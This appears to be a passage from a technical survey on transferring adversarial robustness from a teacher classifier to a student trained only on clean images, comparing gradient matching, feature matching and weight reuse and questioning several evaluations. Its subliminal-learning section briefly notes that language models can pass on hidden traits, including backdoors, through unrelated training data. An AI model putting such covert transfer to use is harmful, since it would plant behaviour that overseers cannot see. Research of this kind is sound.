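| 0.003 (0.77/255) | 42.5% | 31.9% | 32.6% | 0.4% | 6.0% |
| 0.005 (1.28/255) | 35.0% | 19.1% | 13.4% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 (2.55/255) | 30.0% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

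The ResNet18 student kept 75% of its teacher's robust accuracy against perturbations of 0.77/255 but only 13% at 2.55/255. Matching input gradients at the clean image seems to help only very close to that image, as one would expect if the networks are not linear over longer distances.

Shao and colleagues used KDIGA to fine-tune a pretrained ViT-S, a small vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its clean accuracy did not fall. In their text, they attribute the normal ResNet18's scores to the normal ViT-S, which exaggerates the gain. At 0.77/255, ViT-S improved from 6.0% to 32.6%, not from the 0.4% given in the text.

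The teacher's AutoAttack scores may not be reliable either. They are all multiples of 2.5, as they would be in a test on only 40 images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list another adversarially trained ResNet-50, with similar clean accuracy, at 34.96% under AutoAttack at 4/255, which is higher than the 30.0% this teacher scored at a smaller radius. If the teacher is more robust than its scores in the table indicate, the student kept an even smaller share of its robustness.

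The student's size doesn't explain why it is less robust than the teacher. Under a 40-step PGD attack at 2.55/255, the teacher scored 49.0%, while the ResNet18, ResNet50 and ResNet101 students scored 9.2%, 12.4% and 12.7%. The ResNet50 student has the same architecture as the teacher, so it could represent the teacher exactly, but training on the teacher's outputs and gradients on clean images didn't make it as robust.

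### Inheritance or smoothing?

Students gained robustness from KDIGA, at least at small radii, but they didn't necessarily get it from the teacher. The square of the gradient term shows why:

$$\|g_s-g_t\|_2^2 = \|g_s\|_2^2 - 2\,g_s\cdot g_t + \|g_t\|_2^2 .$$

The first part of the loss penalises large gradients in the student, whatever the teacher. Only the middle part rewards the student for matching the direction of the teacher's gradients, and the last part is a constant. If the teacher is very confident on the training images, its gradients there are close to zero even if it has no robustness. The student then learns to have small gradients, which makes it smoother around clean images.

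We can compare the two explanations using Shao and colleagues' experiments with normally trained transformers as teachers. All the students below are ResNet18s evaluated on ImageNet under AutoAttack. DeiT-S is a transformer similar to ViT-S but trained differently, and ViT-B is a larger version of ViT-S.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy at 0.77/255 | Student at 0.77/255 | Student at 1.28/255 | Student at 2.55/255 |
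|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-S, normal | 6.0% | 25.0% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| ViT-B, normal | 5.4% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-S, normal | 0.0% | 23.7% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| ResNet50, adversarial | 42.5% | 31.9% | 19.1% | 3.9% |

The DeiT-S result is the most striking, since a student can't inherit robustness from a teacher with none, but that teacher's figures are doubtful. It scored 0.0% under AutoAttack but 17.6% under PGD at the same radius, and the paper lists its clean accuracy as both 80.1% and 77.7%. ViT-S is a safer example, because its student was four times as robust as ViT-S at 0.77/255.

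At that radius, the ViT-S student gained 24.6 points over a normal ResNet18, while the student of the adversarially trained teacher gained 31.5, so more than three quarters of the improvement did not require adversarial training. The proportion falls to about half at 1.28/255 and less than a fifth at 2.55/255. The robust teacher's added benefit came mostly at radii where little robustness was left, and even that could be due to further smoothing, because the teachers also differ in architecture and gradient size.

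The workshop version removes the robust teacher altogether. A normally trained MobileNetV2, with 0% robust accuracy, taught a student of the same architecture using KDIGA, and that student then became the next teacher. After one round, the student reached 32.98% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. After six rounds, the student reached 50.77%, with 94.43% clean accuracy. Adversarial training of the same architecture gives 46.90% robust accuracy and 80.50% clean accuracy.

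The appendix's warning about AutoAttack also applies to the self-distilled students, whose results, if real, would make a robust teacher unnecessary. A confident normal teacher has input gradients near zero on clean images, and a student can match them and still have adversarial examples close to those images. Some gradient masking is more plausible than the students being both more robust than an adversarially trained network and 14 points more accurate on clean images.

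### A robust teacher from another dataset

Chan, Tay and Ong (2019) matched gradients before Shao and colleagues did. In *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, they took a network that was robust on one dataset, fine-tuned it on another, and trained a student to match its input gradients on clean images from the second dataset.

The method compares gradients with two losses. One measures the squared pixel-by-pixel difference, much as KDIGA does. The other uses a discriminator, a third network that learns to tell the teacher's gradients from the student's, while the student learns to produce gradients that the discriminator can't tell apart from the teacher's. This second loss favors gradients that look like a robust network's, even if they don't match the teacher's exactly on that image. The discriminator contributed more to robustness than the pixel-by-pixel loss. On CIFAR-100, the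 student reached 21.7% robust accuracy with both losses, 16.0% with the discriminator alone and 3.9% with the pixel-by-pixel loss alone.

The best-known result uses a teacher trained on MNIST. A WideResNet student trained on CIFAR-10 reached 93.6% clean accuracy and 43.5% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255, while an adversarially trained WideResNet reached 87.25% and 45.9%. Each epoch took 347 seconds, compared with 815 for adversarial training. With a teacher trained on Tiny-ImageNet, whose photographs look much more like CIFAR-10's, the student's robust accuracy was only 32.4%.

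This is strange if the student inherits its robustness, because its direct teacher, the fine-tuned MNIST network, scored only 0.12% under attack on CIFAR-10, more than 43 points below the student. Perhaps the gradients of a robust digit classifier still have a useful general form, such as following the edges of objects, even when its predictions on photographs are fragile. Chan and colleagues argue something close to this, and *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) offers some support. It found that more robust networks have gradients that align better with the image, although the link weakens as networks become less linear.

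The main weakness is again the attack used for evaluation. The accuracy of one variant of Chan and colleagues' method fell from 58.8% under 5-step PGD to 18.7% under 100-step PGD, which suggests that short attacks were far from finding the worst perturbation. They didn't test with AutoAttack. KDIGA students proved vulnerable to AutoAttack despite good PGD scores, so the 43.5% result needs to be tested with it before it counts as evidence of transfer.

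### Small gradients without a teacher

The cleanest evidence for smoothing comes from training with no teacher at all. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained networks on clean ImageNet images with the loss

$$0.8\,L(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1 ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is 4/255 and $\sigma$ is a constant that adjusts for the scaling of the pixels. The penalty adds up absolute derivatives, which suits a per-pixel attack better than the Euclidean length in KDIGA.

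On a pretrained Swin transformer, this penalty gave 51.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the full 4/255, against 56.12% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 77.78% with the penalty and 77.20% with adversarial training. Simple gradient masking is unlikely to explain the robust accuracy, since it was measured with AutoAttack. A network trained only on clean images, without a robust teacher, can therefore become almost as robust as an adversarially trained one.

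The results depended heavily on the activation function. With ReLU, a ResNet-50 trained with the penalty reached only 16.94% clean and 6.82% robust accuracy. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced ReLU with GeLU, a smooth version of it, the same training gave 60.34% clean and 30.00% robust accuracy, close to the 32.64% robust accuracy from adversarial training. In a ReLU network, a small change to the weights can switch a unit on or off and make the input gradient jump, so gradient descent on a loss that contains this gradient can fail. The researchers also needed an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate.

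Both findings suggest that KDIGA's experiments with ReLU students weren't a fair test. Shao and colleagues trained their ResNet18 with ordinary stochastic gradient descent at an initial learning rate of 0.1. But smooth units aren't sufficient. The ViT-S student trained with KDIGA uses GeLU and still scored only 1.1% at 2.55/255, perhaps because fine-tuning at a very low learning rate changed the network too little.

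Some robustness gap to adversarial training remains even in the best case. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) cites work that treats adversarial training as a form of gradient regularisation with a nonlocal gradient, which depends on the loss across the whole neighbourhood of an image. A penalty on the gradient at the clean image measures the gradient only at the centre of that neighbourhood.

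The direction of a gradient can also provide robustness by itself. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer to align its gradients with the edges in each image, without limiting their size, and it reached 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255. However, the direction came from a standard edge filter, and no robust network was involved.

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, come closest to showing that matching the direction of a teacher's gradients improves robustness. They trained students on the true labels, with an extra loss that kept the students' input gradients small and aligned them with those of an adversarially trained network. They report that this made networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 more robust than penalising the Jacobian's size alone. Averaging the teacher's gradients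 over noisy copies of each image improved robustness further. They take this as a sign that the student did more than copy an existing robust model.

KDIGA lacks the corresponding control. Training the same student twice, once to match the robust teacher's input gradients and once to push its own towards zero, would separate the teacher's contribution from the effect of smoothing alone. The comparison would need AutoAttack, smooth activation functions and a radius of at least 4/255. The radius matters because at 0.77/255 a normal transformer's student already does nearly as well as a robust teacher's.

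## Matching the teacher's internal features or starting from its weights

Matching input gradients requires extra backward passes, and the students trained this way did poorly under AutoAttack. Copying internal features takes less compute because the forward pass that produces the teacher's soft label also produces those features.

### What a feature-matching loss compares

Most layers of a classifier turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, its internal features. The last layer then calculates each class's logit as a weighted sum of them:

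$$z(x) = W g(x) + b .$$

Soft-label distillation compares only the final outputs of the student and teacher. A feature-matching loss compares their internal features, either at the penultimate layer or at several earlier points.

The features contain much more information about each image than soft labels do. ResNet18 has 512 of them in its penultimate layer, so the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images give the student about 25 million numbers to match, compared with 450,000 from soft labels. But all of these numbers come from clean images, so the two-pixel problem remains. If the teacher's only feature is the strong pixel $x_1$, a student can compute $10x_2$ instead and match it on every data point. Matching hundreds of features presumably makes such shortcuts harder to find, but doesn't rule them out.

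The two lists must also have the same length. If the networks differ in width, researchers can add a layer that converts one list to the length of the other, or pool neighbouring values.

### Robust Representation Matching

Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, match the penultimate layer. Their student minimises, on clean images,

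$$\lambda\, L_{CE}(x,y) + L_R\left(g_S(x), g_T(x)\right),$$

where $L_{CE}$ is cross-entropy on the true label and $L_R$ measures the mismatch between the features. On CIFAR-10 they use cosine similarity for $L_R$, which compares the directions of the two feature vectors and ignores their lengths. The true labels are necessary because $L_R$ has no effect on the student's last layer, which would otherwise never train. They can have a very small weight, though. Robust accuracy hardly changed for $\lambda$ between 0.00005 and 0.01, and fell when $\lambda$ was larger.

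The student was a ResNet50, which has 2,048 features in its penultimate layer. The teachers, a ResNet18 and a VGG11 (an older design without ResNet's shortcut connections), have 512 each. Vaishnavi and colleagues added a fully connected layer to the ResNet50 to reduce its features to 512. They attacked the networks at a radius of 8/255 with AutoPGD, a self-adjusting version of PGD, using the cross-entropy loss, 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

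| ResNet50 trained by | Passes through the data | Training time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 150 | 1,808 min | 85.50% | 48.38% |
| Adversarial training, accelerated | 40 | 193 min | 83.73% | 50.47% |
| Feature matching, VGG11 teacher | 48 | 30 min | 76.17% | 49.30% |
| Feature matching, ResNet18 teacher | 48 | 32 min | 80.32% | 48.67% |

Feature matching was about 58 times faster than ordinary adversarial training, but much of that came from fewer passes, lower-precision arithmetic and a faster learning-rate schedule. It was six times faster than adversarial training with the same speed-ups, or 2.7 times counting the teacher's training time. The accelerated adversarial training also gave higher clean and robust accuracy than either student.

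In the VGG11 result, the teacher oddly had 44.11% robust accuracy, five points less than its student, even though Vaishnavi and colleagues attacked the teacher with fewer steps and restarts. A larger student might use the same features better, but the attack might also have missed some adversarial examples. AutoPGD with cross-entropy is only one of AutoAttack's four parts and on its own can badly overstate robustness. Without a full AutoAttack result, the students' scores of about 49% are provisional.

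The method also worked on Restricted-ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones. Attacks could change each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 3. With a small AlexNet teacher that scored 75.24% under attack, a ResNet50 student reached 67.90% and a VGG16 student 73.30%. Adversarial training gave the same two architectures 84.36% and 80.91%, but training the ResNet50 this way took about 254 hours instead of 14. Most of a small teacher's robustness can therefore transfer to a larger student, but adversarial training can make the larger network more robust.

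### How plain distillation did in the same test

Vaishnavi and colleagues also ran plain distillation on clean inputs, with no weight on the true labels. The student was again a ResNet50, but the attack could change each input by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.0, so the student's scores aren't directly comparable with those at 8/255.

| Teacher | Method | Student's clean accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
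|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | Soft labels | 80.12% | 20.89% |
| VGG11 | Features | 78.53% | 47.24% |
| ResNet18 | Soft labels | 83.72% | 2.83% |
| ResNet18 | Features | 80.80% | 46.18% |

With the ResNet18 teacher, the student gained sixteen times as much robustness from features as from soft labels. Vaishnavi and colleagues attribute this to an accurate teacher's outputs resembling the true labels, so the student can learn little else from them. The clean accuracies fit this explanation, since both soft-label students were more accurate than their teachers, as was Goldblum and colleagues' WideResNet student.

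Vaishnavi and colleagues also found gradient masking in the soft-label students. At temperature 1, the students looked about as robust as Goldblum and colleagues had reported, but their accuracy dropped sharply under attacks at temperature 30, the temperature used in training. Vaishnavi and colleagues concluded that plain distillation isn't a feasible way to transfer robustness.

This may not undermine Goldblum and colleagues' 38.21%, because the teachers were different. Vaishnavi and colleagues trained their teachers at temperature 30, which can inflate the logits that the students copy, as in defensive distillation. Goldblum and colleagues used standard robust teachers, which should avoid this problem, but attacking their student at temperature 30 as well would settle whether the 38.21% holds up.

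Goldblum and colleagues' most successful teacher was a ResNet18, but Vaishnavi and colleagues' ResNet18 passed on almost no robustness through soft labels, so the architecture alone doesn't make a teacher easy to copy. Goldblum's ResNet18 classified 76.54% of clean images correctly and Vaishnavi's classified 82.38%. Perhaps soft labels transfer more robustness from a teacher that fits its training data less closely.

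### Activated channel maps

*MixACM* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) matches features throughout the network instead of only at the end. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of channels, each a grid showing where in the image some learned pattern appears. The method keeps only the largest value in each channel, which measures how strongly the pattern appears anywhere in the image. The resulting list of one number per channel is called the activated channel map.

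With $a_i^T$ and $a_i^S$ for the teacher's and student's maps after block $i$ of the network, the loss is

$$L_{ACM} = \sum_i \left\| \frac{a_i^T}{\|a_i^T\|_2} - \frac{a_i^S}{\|a_i^S\|_2} \right\|_2^2 .$$

Because each map is divided by its Euclidean length, the loss depends only on the relative strengths of the channels. If the teacher's map is (3, 4, 0) and the student's is (6, 8, 0), the loss is zero. If the student's is (0, 4, 3), the loss is 0.72, because the student responds to the third pattern where the teacher responds to the first. When the networks have different widths, Awais and colleagues use pooling to give one map the same number of entries as the other.

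Earlier work found that adversarial examples often activate channels that natural images rarely use, and that adversarial training makes the two activation patterns more alike. Awais and colleagues reasoned from this that a student could learn the robust pattern directly from the teacher.

They combined this loss with soft labels and mixup, a data augmentation method that blends two random training images and their labels in the same random proportion. The student and teacher both process the blended image. On CIFAR-10, they gave the true labels 5% of the weight in the label terms and the soft labels 95%, and multiplied the channel-map loss by 5,000.

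Most of the experiments used a robust WideResNet-28-10 as the teacher. The main student was a WideResNet-34-10, attacked at 8/255.

| Training of the WideResNet-34-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Soft labels only | 89.38% | 0.21% | 0% |
| Channel maps and soft labels, without mixup | 91.17% | 49.53% | 47.38% |
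| Channel maps and soft labels, with mixup | 90.76% | 56.65% | 53.93% |

The student without mixup saw only training images with ordinary crops and flips, and reached 47.38% accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs. This is much stronger evidence for clean distillation than the PGD-20 results from soft labels, because the student's accuracy was only about two points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-100. The student even beat the adversarially trained network, though the student's teacher was trained with a newer recipe.

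Awais and colleagues ran Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, separately on a smaller WideResNet-16-10 student. The student trained with mixup scored 60.20% under Square Attack and 48.09% under PGD-20. If misleading gradients had weakened PGD, Square Attack might well have lowered accuracy more than PGD did.

The soft-label baseline scored 0% under AutoAttack with the WideResNet-16-10 student on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although Awais and colleagues say they used the best settings from the original paper. Goldblum and colleagues also found weak transfer with WideResNet teachers.

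On ImageNet, Awais and colleagues trained a ResNet50 student with mixup and an adversarially trained ResNet50 teacher. The student reached 59.64% clean accuracy and 31.39% under PGD-100 at 4/255, close to the 60.21% and 31.82% of a network trained with a fast form of adversarial training. They don't give an AutoAttack score. Still, the ResNet50 that Shao and colleagues trained by gradient matching scored only 12.4% under a shorter attack at a smaller radius, so matching channel maps seems to transfer much more robustness on this dataset.

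### Which parts of the method matter

Awais and colleagues removed components of the method and measured the WideResNet-34-10 student's accuracy under PGD-100. The student reached 52.29% without soft labels and 48.38% without soft labels or mixup, but only 0.21% with soft labels alone. Nearly all the transfer therefore depends on the channel maps.

According to the loss formula, removing the soft labels gives the true labels full weight. In Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, a 5% weight on the true labels was enough to destroy most of the robustness. The channel-map loss evidently prevents this, perhaps because a student that relied on fragile patterns would activate different channels.

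They then matched the maps at only some blocks, keeping mixup and soft labels:

| Blocks matched | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first layer's output | 86.00% | 0.31% |
| Only the early block after it | 86.36% | 17.24% |
| Only the middle block | 88.30% | 39.37% |
| Only the last block | 91.18% | 33.13% |
| The middle and last blocks | 90.69% | 52.79% |
| All of them | 90.76% | 56.65% |

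Among single blocks, the middle one gave the most robustness and the last one gave the highest clean accuracy, but they worked best together. The student that matched only the first layer's map also used soft labels and mixup, and had almost no robustness. Mixup therefore doesn't make soft labels transfer robustness in this setup, although a student trained with soft labels and mixup but no map loss would have been a cleaner test.

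This result also puts the paper's theory in perspective. Awais and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,

$$\tilde{L}(f,D) + \alpha\,\tilde{L}(f,D_{dis}) \le L_{mix}(f,D) + \alpha\,L_{mix}(f,D_{dis}),$$

where $\tilde{L}$ is the loss under attack, $L_{mix}$ is the loss on blended images, $D$ contains the true labels and $D_{dis}$ contains the teacher's outputs as labels. A student with a low loss on blends should then also have a low loss under attack. But the theorem covers only two classes and networks with ReLU or max-pooling, while the experiments had at least ten classes and the students shared their teachers' activation functions, such as the smooth Swish. The inequality also doesn't contain the channel maps, so it can't explain why the method depends on them.

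### Do blended images count as clean?

Mixup chooses the second image and the proportions at random, without using either network's gradients. The blended image isn't designed to fool a network, so it counts as a clean input under the definition used here. It is also usually far outside the attacker's radius, since blending a black pixel equally with a white one moves each by half the full range.

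But a blend of two images is less like an ordinary photograph than a crop or a flip is, so the 47.38% without mixup is a better measure of what a student can learn from natural images than the 53.93% with it. Mixup adds six and a half points, about as much as flips and crops added under PGD-20 in Goldblum and colleagues' experiments.

### Small students fail

Feature matching was weakest with small students. The table compares the robust accuracy of both methods with that of adversarial training on the same student architecture. The attack was AutoPGD with a Euclidean limit of 1.0 for the first four students and PGD-20 at 8/255 for the last three.

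| Teacher | Student | Method | Student | Same architecture, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ResNet50 | Penultimate features | 47.54% | 48.65% |
| ResNet50 | ResNet18 | Penultimate features | 40.56% | 48.99% |
| ResNet50 | VGG19 | Penultimate features | 28.03% | 45.52% |
| ResNet50 | VGG11 | Penultimate features | 23.74% | 46.08% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-16-10 | Channel maps | 48.09% | 47.55% |
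| WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-16-5 | Channel maps | 36.95% | 48.11% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-10-1 | Channel maps | 1.15% | 38.85% |

The smallest student, WideResNet-10-1, has 0.21% as many parameters as its teacher. It had nearly the same clean accuracy as its adversarially trained counterpart (66.65% and 67.11%) but almost no robustness. Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that simpler students can't learn a complex teacher's features. The last column shows that these students can learn robust features, so the difficulty seems to be in reproducing those of a larger network.

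Architecture family may matter as well as size. A ResNet50 teacher worked badly with both VGG students, which belong to a different family, although a VGG11 teacher worked well with a ResNet50 student. Awais and colleagues always used students from the same family as their teachers, so their strongest results don't show whether channel maps transfer between families.

### Retraining part of a robust network

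A student can also copy the teacher's weights. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) divided two adversarially trained WideResNets, one for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100, into 17 blocks each. They reinitialized the last block and retrained it on clean images with the true labels, keeping the rest frozen. They then repeated this with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on.

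When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the final blocks of a robust network on clean images, its robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 didn't fall. It rose slightly when they retrained just the last normalisation block and the classification layer, but dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks. They concluded that robustness comes mainly from the feature extractor, the layers that turn the image into features. The last layers can learn from clean images alone as long as the features they receive hardly change under attack.

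Depth is only a rough guide to which layers matter. Robust critical fine-tuning tests each module by changing its weights, within a set limit, to raise the loss on adversarial examples as much as possible while all other weights stay fixed. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (2023) argues that fine-tuning a module shouldn't harm robustness if the loss rises only slightly in this test. Even if the loss rises more, fine-tuning the module may not harm robustness, because ordinary training doesn't select the most harmful weight change.

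The frozen layers can also support a new task. Shafahi and colleagues took the CIFAR-100 network, froze everything but the last layer, and trained that layer on clean CIFAR-10 images. The resulting network correctly classified 72.05% of clean images and 17.70% of attacked ones. With the frozen layers of a normal CIFAR-100 network, the figures were 83.05% and 0%. The robustness therefore came from the frozen layers, though it was much lower than the 45.84% of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

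Deeper classifiers on top of the frozen features produced some false robustness. With five hidden layers on a normal ImageNet network's features, CIFAR-100 accuracy rose from 0% to 6.61% under PGD-20, but it was 0% again under an attack whose loss doesn't saturate. Classifiers built on robust features kept their robustness under this attack. Shafahi and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, which came later, but this check makes simple masking a less likely explanation for that robustness.

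### A penalty for drifting from the robust features

Freezing the feature extractor limits accuracy on the new task. Shafahi and colleagues therefore also let all the weights change, but added a penalty when the features moved away from the original ones:

$$L_{CE}(x,y) + \lambda_d\, \|g(x) - g_0(x)\|_2 .$$

Here $g_0$ is the feature extractor of the original robust network, and $x$ is always a clean image. The loss is close to the one Vaishnavi and colleagues used, except that the student starts with the teacher's weights. The first half of training updated only the last layer. The table shows results for the CIFAR-100 network after training on CIFAR-10.

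| Weight on the penalty ($\lambda_d$) | Clean accuracy | PGD-20, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Feature extractor frozen | 72.05% | 17.70% |

Starting from robust weights wasn't enough, because training on clean images with almost no penalty removed nearly all the robustness. With a penalty weight of $\lambda_d = 0.005$, the network matched the frozen network's robust accuracy and was seven percentage points more accurate on clean images.

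Keeping robustness was much easier when the task stayed the same. Shafahi and colleagues retrained the robust CIFAR-10 network on clean CIFAR-10 images with a penalty weight of 0.0001 and got 87.81% clean and 46.54% robust accuracy, up from 87.25% and 45.84% before retraining. Even with a weight of 0.00001, robust accuracy was 45.31%. The network already classified most of these images correctly, so fitting the true labels required less change to its features. Without a run at zero penalty, it's unclear how much the penalty helped here.

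### Why robustness is easier to keep than to create

The two-pixel example shows why the starting weights matter. If a network starts with the robust weights (1, 0) and we train it to double its logit on the same clean data, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of (1, 0.1). The network ends at about (1.99, 0.10), with a radius of 0.96. If it starts with the fragile weights (0, 10) instead, the same training takes it to about (0.99, 10.10), with a radius of 0.18. The two networks agree on every data point. Their weights differ in a direction that the data don't cover, so training never changes that difference.

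Clean training can still damage a robust network. With 100 weak pixels instead of one, the same training gives each weak pixel a small weight, and the robust network's radius falls from 1 to 0.31. Something similar happened to Shafahi and colleagues' network when the penalty was tiny.

A penalty on clean inputs can prevent this damage. In a linear network, gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that the training images cover, and any such movement changes the output on at least one of those images, so the penalty detects it. A fresh student, however, may start with fragile weights in directions that the images don't cover. Those weights affect neither the training loss nor a penalty on clean inputs, so training may not remove them.

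This holds only approximately in a deep network, because the effect of each weight depends on all the others. But it explains why similar penalties on clean features can have such different results. Shafahi and colleagues' network only had to stay near its starting point, while Vaishnavi and colleagues' VGG11 student had to learn robust features from random weights, and largely failed.

### A shared starting point

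In a weaker kind of inheritance, the student starts from the weights the teacher had before its training. The student starts with none of the teacher's robustness but has the same internal layout. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) made this idea prominent when it found that language models can pass on traits through unrelated data. For example, a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second copy of the same base model acquired the preference by training on them.

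They also proved a theorem about why this happens. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss $L$, which changes its weights by $\Delta_T = -\eta_T \nabla L(\theta_0)$. The student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs on an input $x$, using squared error. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs at $x$ with respect to the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, so the student's weights change by $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$. The effect on the teacher's loss is then approximately

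$$\nabla L(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta_S = -\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\,\|J\Delta_T\|_2^2 \le 0 .$$

To a first approximation, the student's step can't increase the loss $L$ that the teacher was trained on, whatever the input $x$ is. If $L$ is the adversarial training loss, this implies that a student that copies the teacher's outputs on clean images, or even on noise, would also take a small step towards the teacher's robustness.

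However, the argument covers only one small step from the shared starting point, and training a robust teacher takes many thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect survives longer training. Their network had ten outputs for classifying MNIST digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on the ten class outputs only, then trained a student from the teacher's initial weights to match the teacher's three extra outputs on random-noise images.

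The student was trained without digit images or class outputs, but it classified 55.28% of test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. On 78% of the training steps, the gradient for matching the extra outputs pointed slightly in the direction that also improves digit classification. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10.14%, but the student still matched the extra outputs just as well.

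In a similar experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), starting from the teacher's initial weights was essential. The student reached 75.16% with those weights and 9.52% with different ones. Training on random noise also worked better than training on real digits.

In language models, the evidence is more mixed. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a student got better at counting letters by training on a better teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a student with a different base model didn't improve. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between models with different initial weights, but it was much weaker. Among the Pythia students that showed a stronger preference than every control, the median increase in preference was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and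 0.8 when they differed in both initial weights and data order.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and disappears with full fine-tuning, but Tang and colleagues observed the effect with full fine-tuning too. The dispute doesn't affect the MNIST experiments, which didn't use LoRA.

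None of these studies measured adversarial robustness. They tested digit accuracy, preferences and skills, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that others have also transferred hidden backdoors. Classifying ordinary digits is much easier than resisting the worst perturbation within a radius, so the theorem gives a reason to test whether robustness transfers but isn't evidence of what the result would be.

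If the PGD-20 results hold up, a student doesn't need to share its teacher's initial weights for robustness to transfer. Goldblum and colleagues' MobileNetV2 reached 38.21% accuracy under PGD-20, and it couldn't have shared initial weights with its ResNet18 teacher because their architectures differ. To test whether sharing initial weights helps, one could adversarially train a ResNet18, distill it on clean images into two other ResNet18s, one with the teacher's initial weights and one with new random weights, and run AutoAttack on both students.

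## Training on images rebuilt from a robust model's features

The methods described so far give the student the teacher's soft labels, gradients, features or weights. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, instead used a robust network only to rebuild every training image. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way, with the true labels and no attacks.

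They describe this as a form of distillation. Soft-label distillation leaves the image unchanged and conveys the teacher's knowledge through the label. Here the label is just "cat", so anything the student learns about robustness has to come from the pixels. They changed only the training set, to show that fragility comes mainly from the data rather than from how networks train.

The method meets the definition of training on clean inputs alone because the rebuilt images contain no perturbations meant to fool the student or the robust network. It is a borderline case, though, because the images aren't photographs and making each one takes a thousand steps along the robust network's gradients.

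### Robust and non-robust features

A feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the animal in it looks. They scale each feature so that it averages zero over the data and has a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0 .$$

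It is also robust if some correlation survives the worst perturbation an attacker can choose:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0 .$$

$\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations, so whether a feature is robust depends on the chosen norm and radius. A useful non-robust feature meets the usefulness condition but not the robustness condition, even with $\gamma = 0$.

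The two-pixel images $(y, 0.1y)$ have one robust feature and one non-robust feature. After scaling, the strong pixel gives $f_1 = x_1$ and the weak pixel gives $f_2 = 10x_2$, and both have a correlation of 1 with the label. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.2, the worst-case correlation is still 0.8 for the strong pixel but drops to $10(0.1-0.2) = -1$ for the weak pixel, which then indicates the wrong class in every image.

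Ordinary training rewards usefulness regardless of robustness, so a network will use both pixels if both help. Ilyas and colleagues argue that real photographs contain many patterns like the weak pixel, and that adversarial examples exist because networks rely on these patterns.

To test this, they perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5, until a normal network put it in a different class, and labelled it with that class. Most of these labels look wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly when the wrong class was chosen at random, and 43.7% when it was always the next class in the list. The network can only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that predict the class of ordinary images. When the perturbations were made using a robust network instead,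 accuracy fell to 25.2% and 5.8%, respectively.

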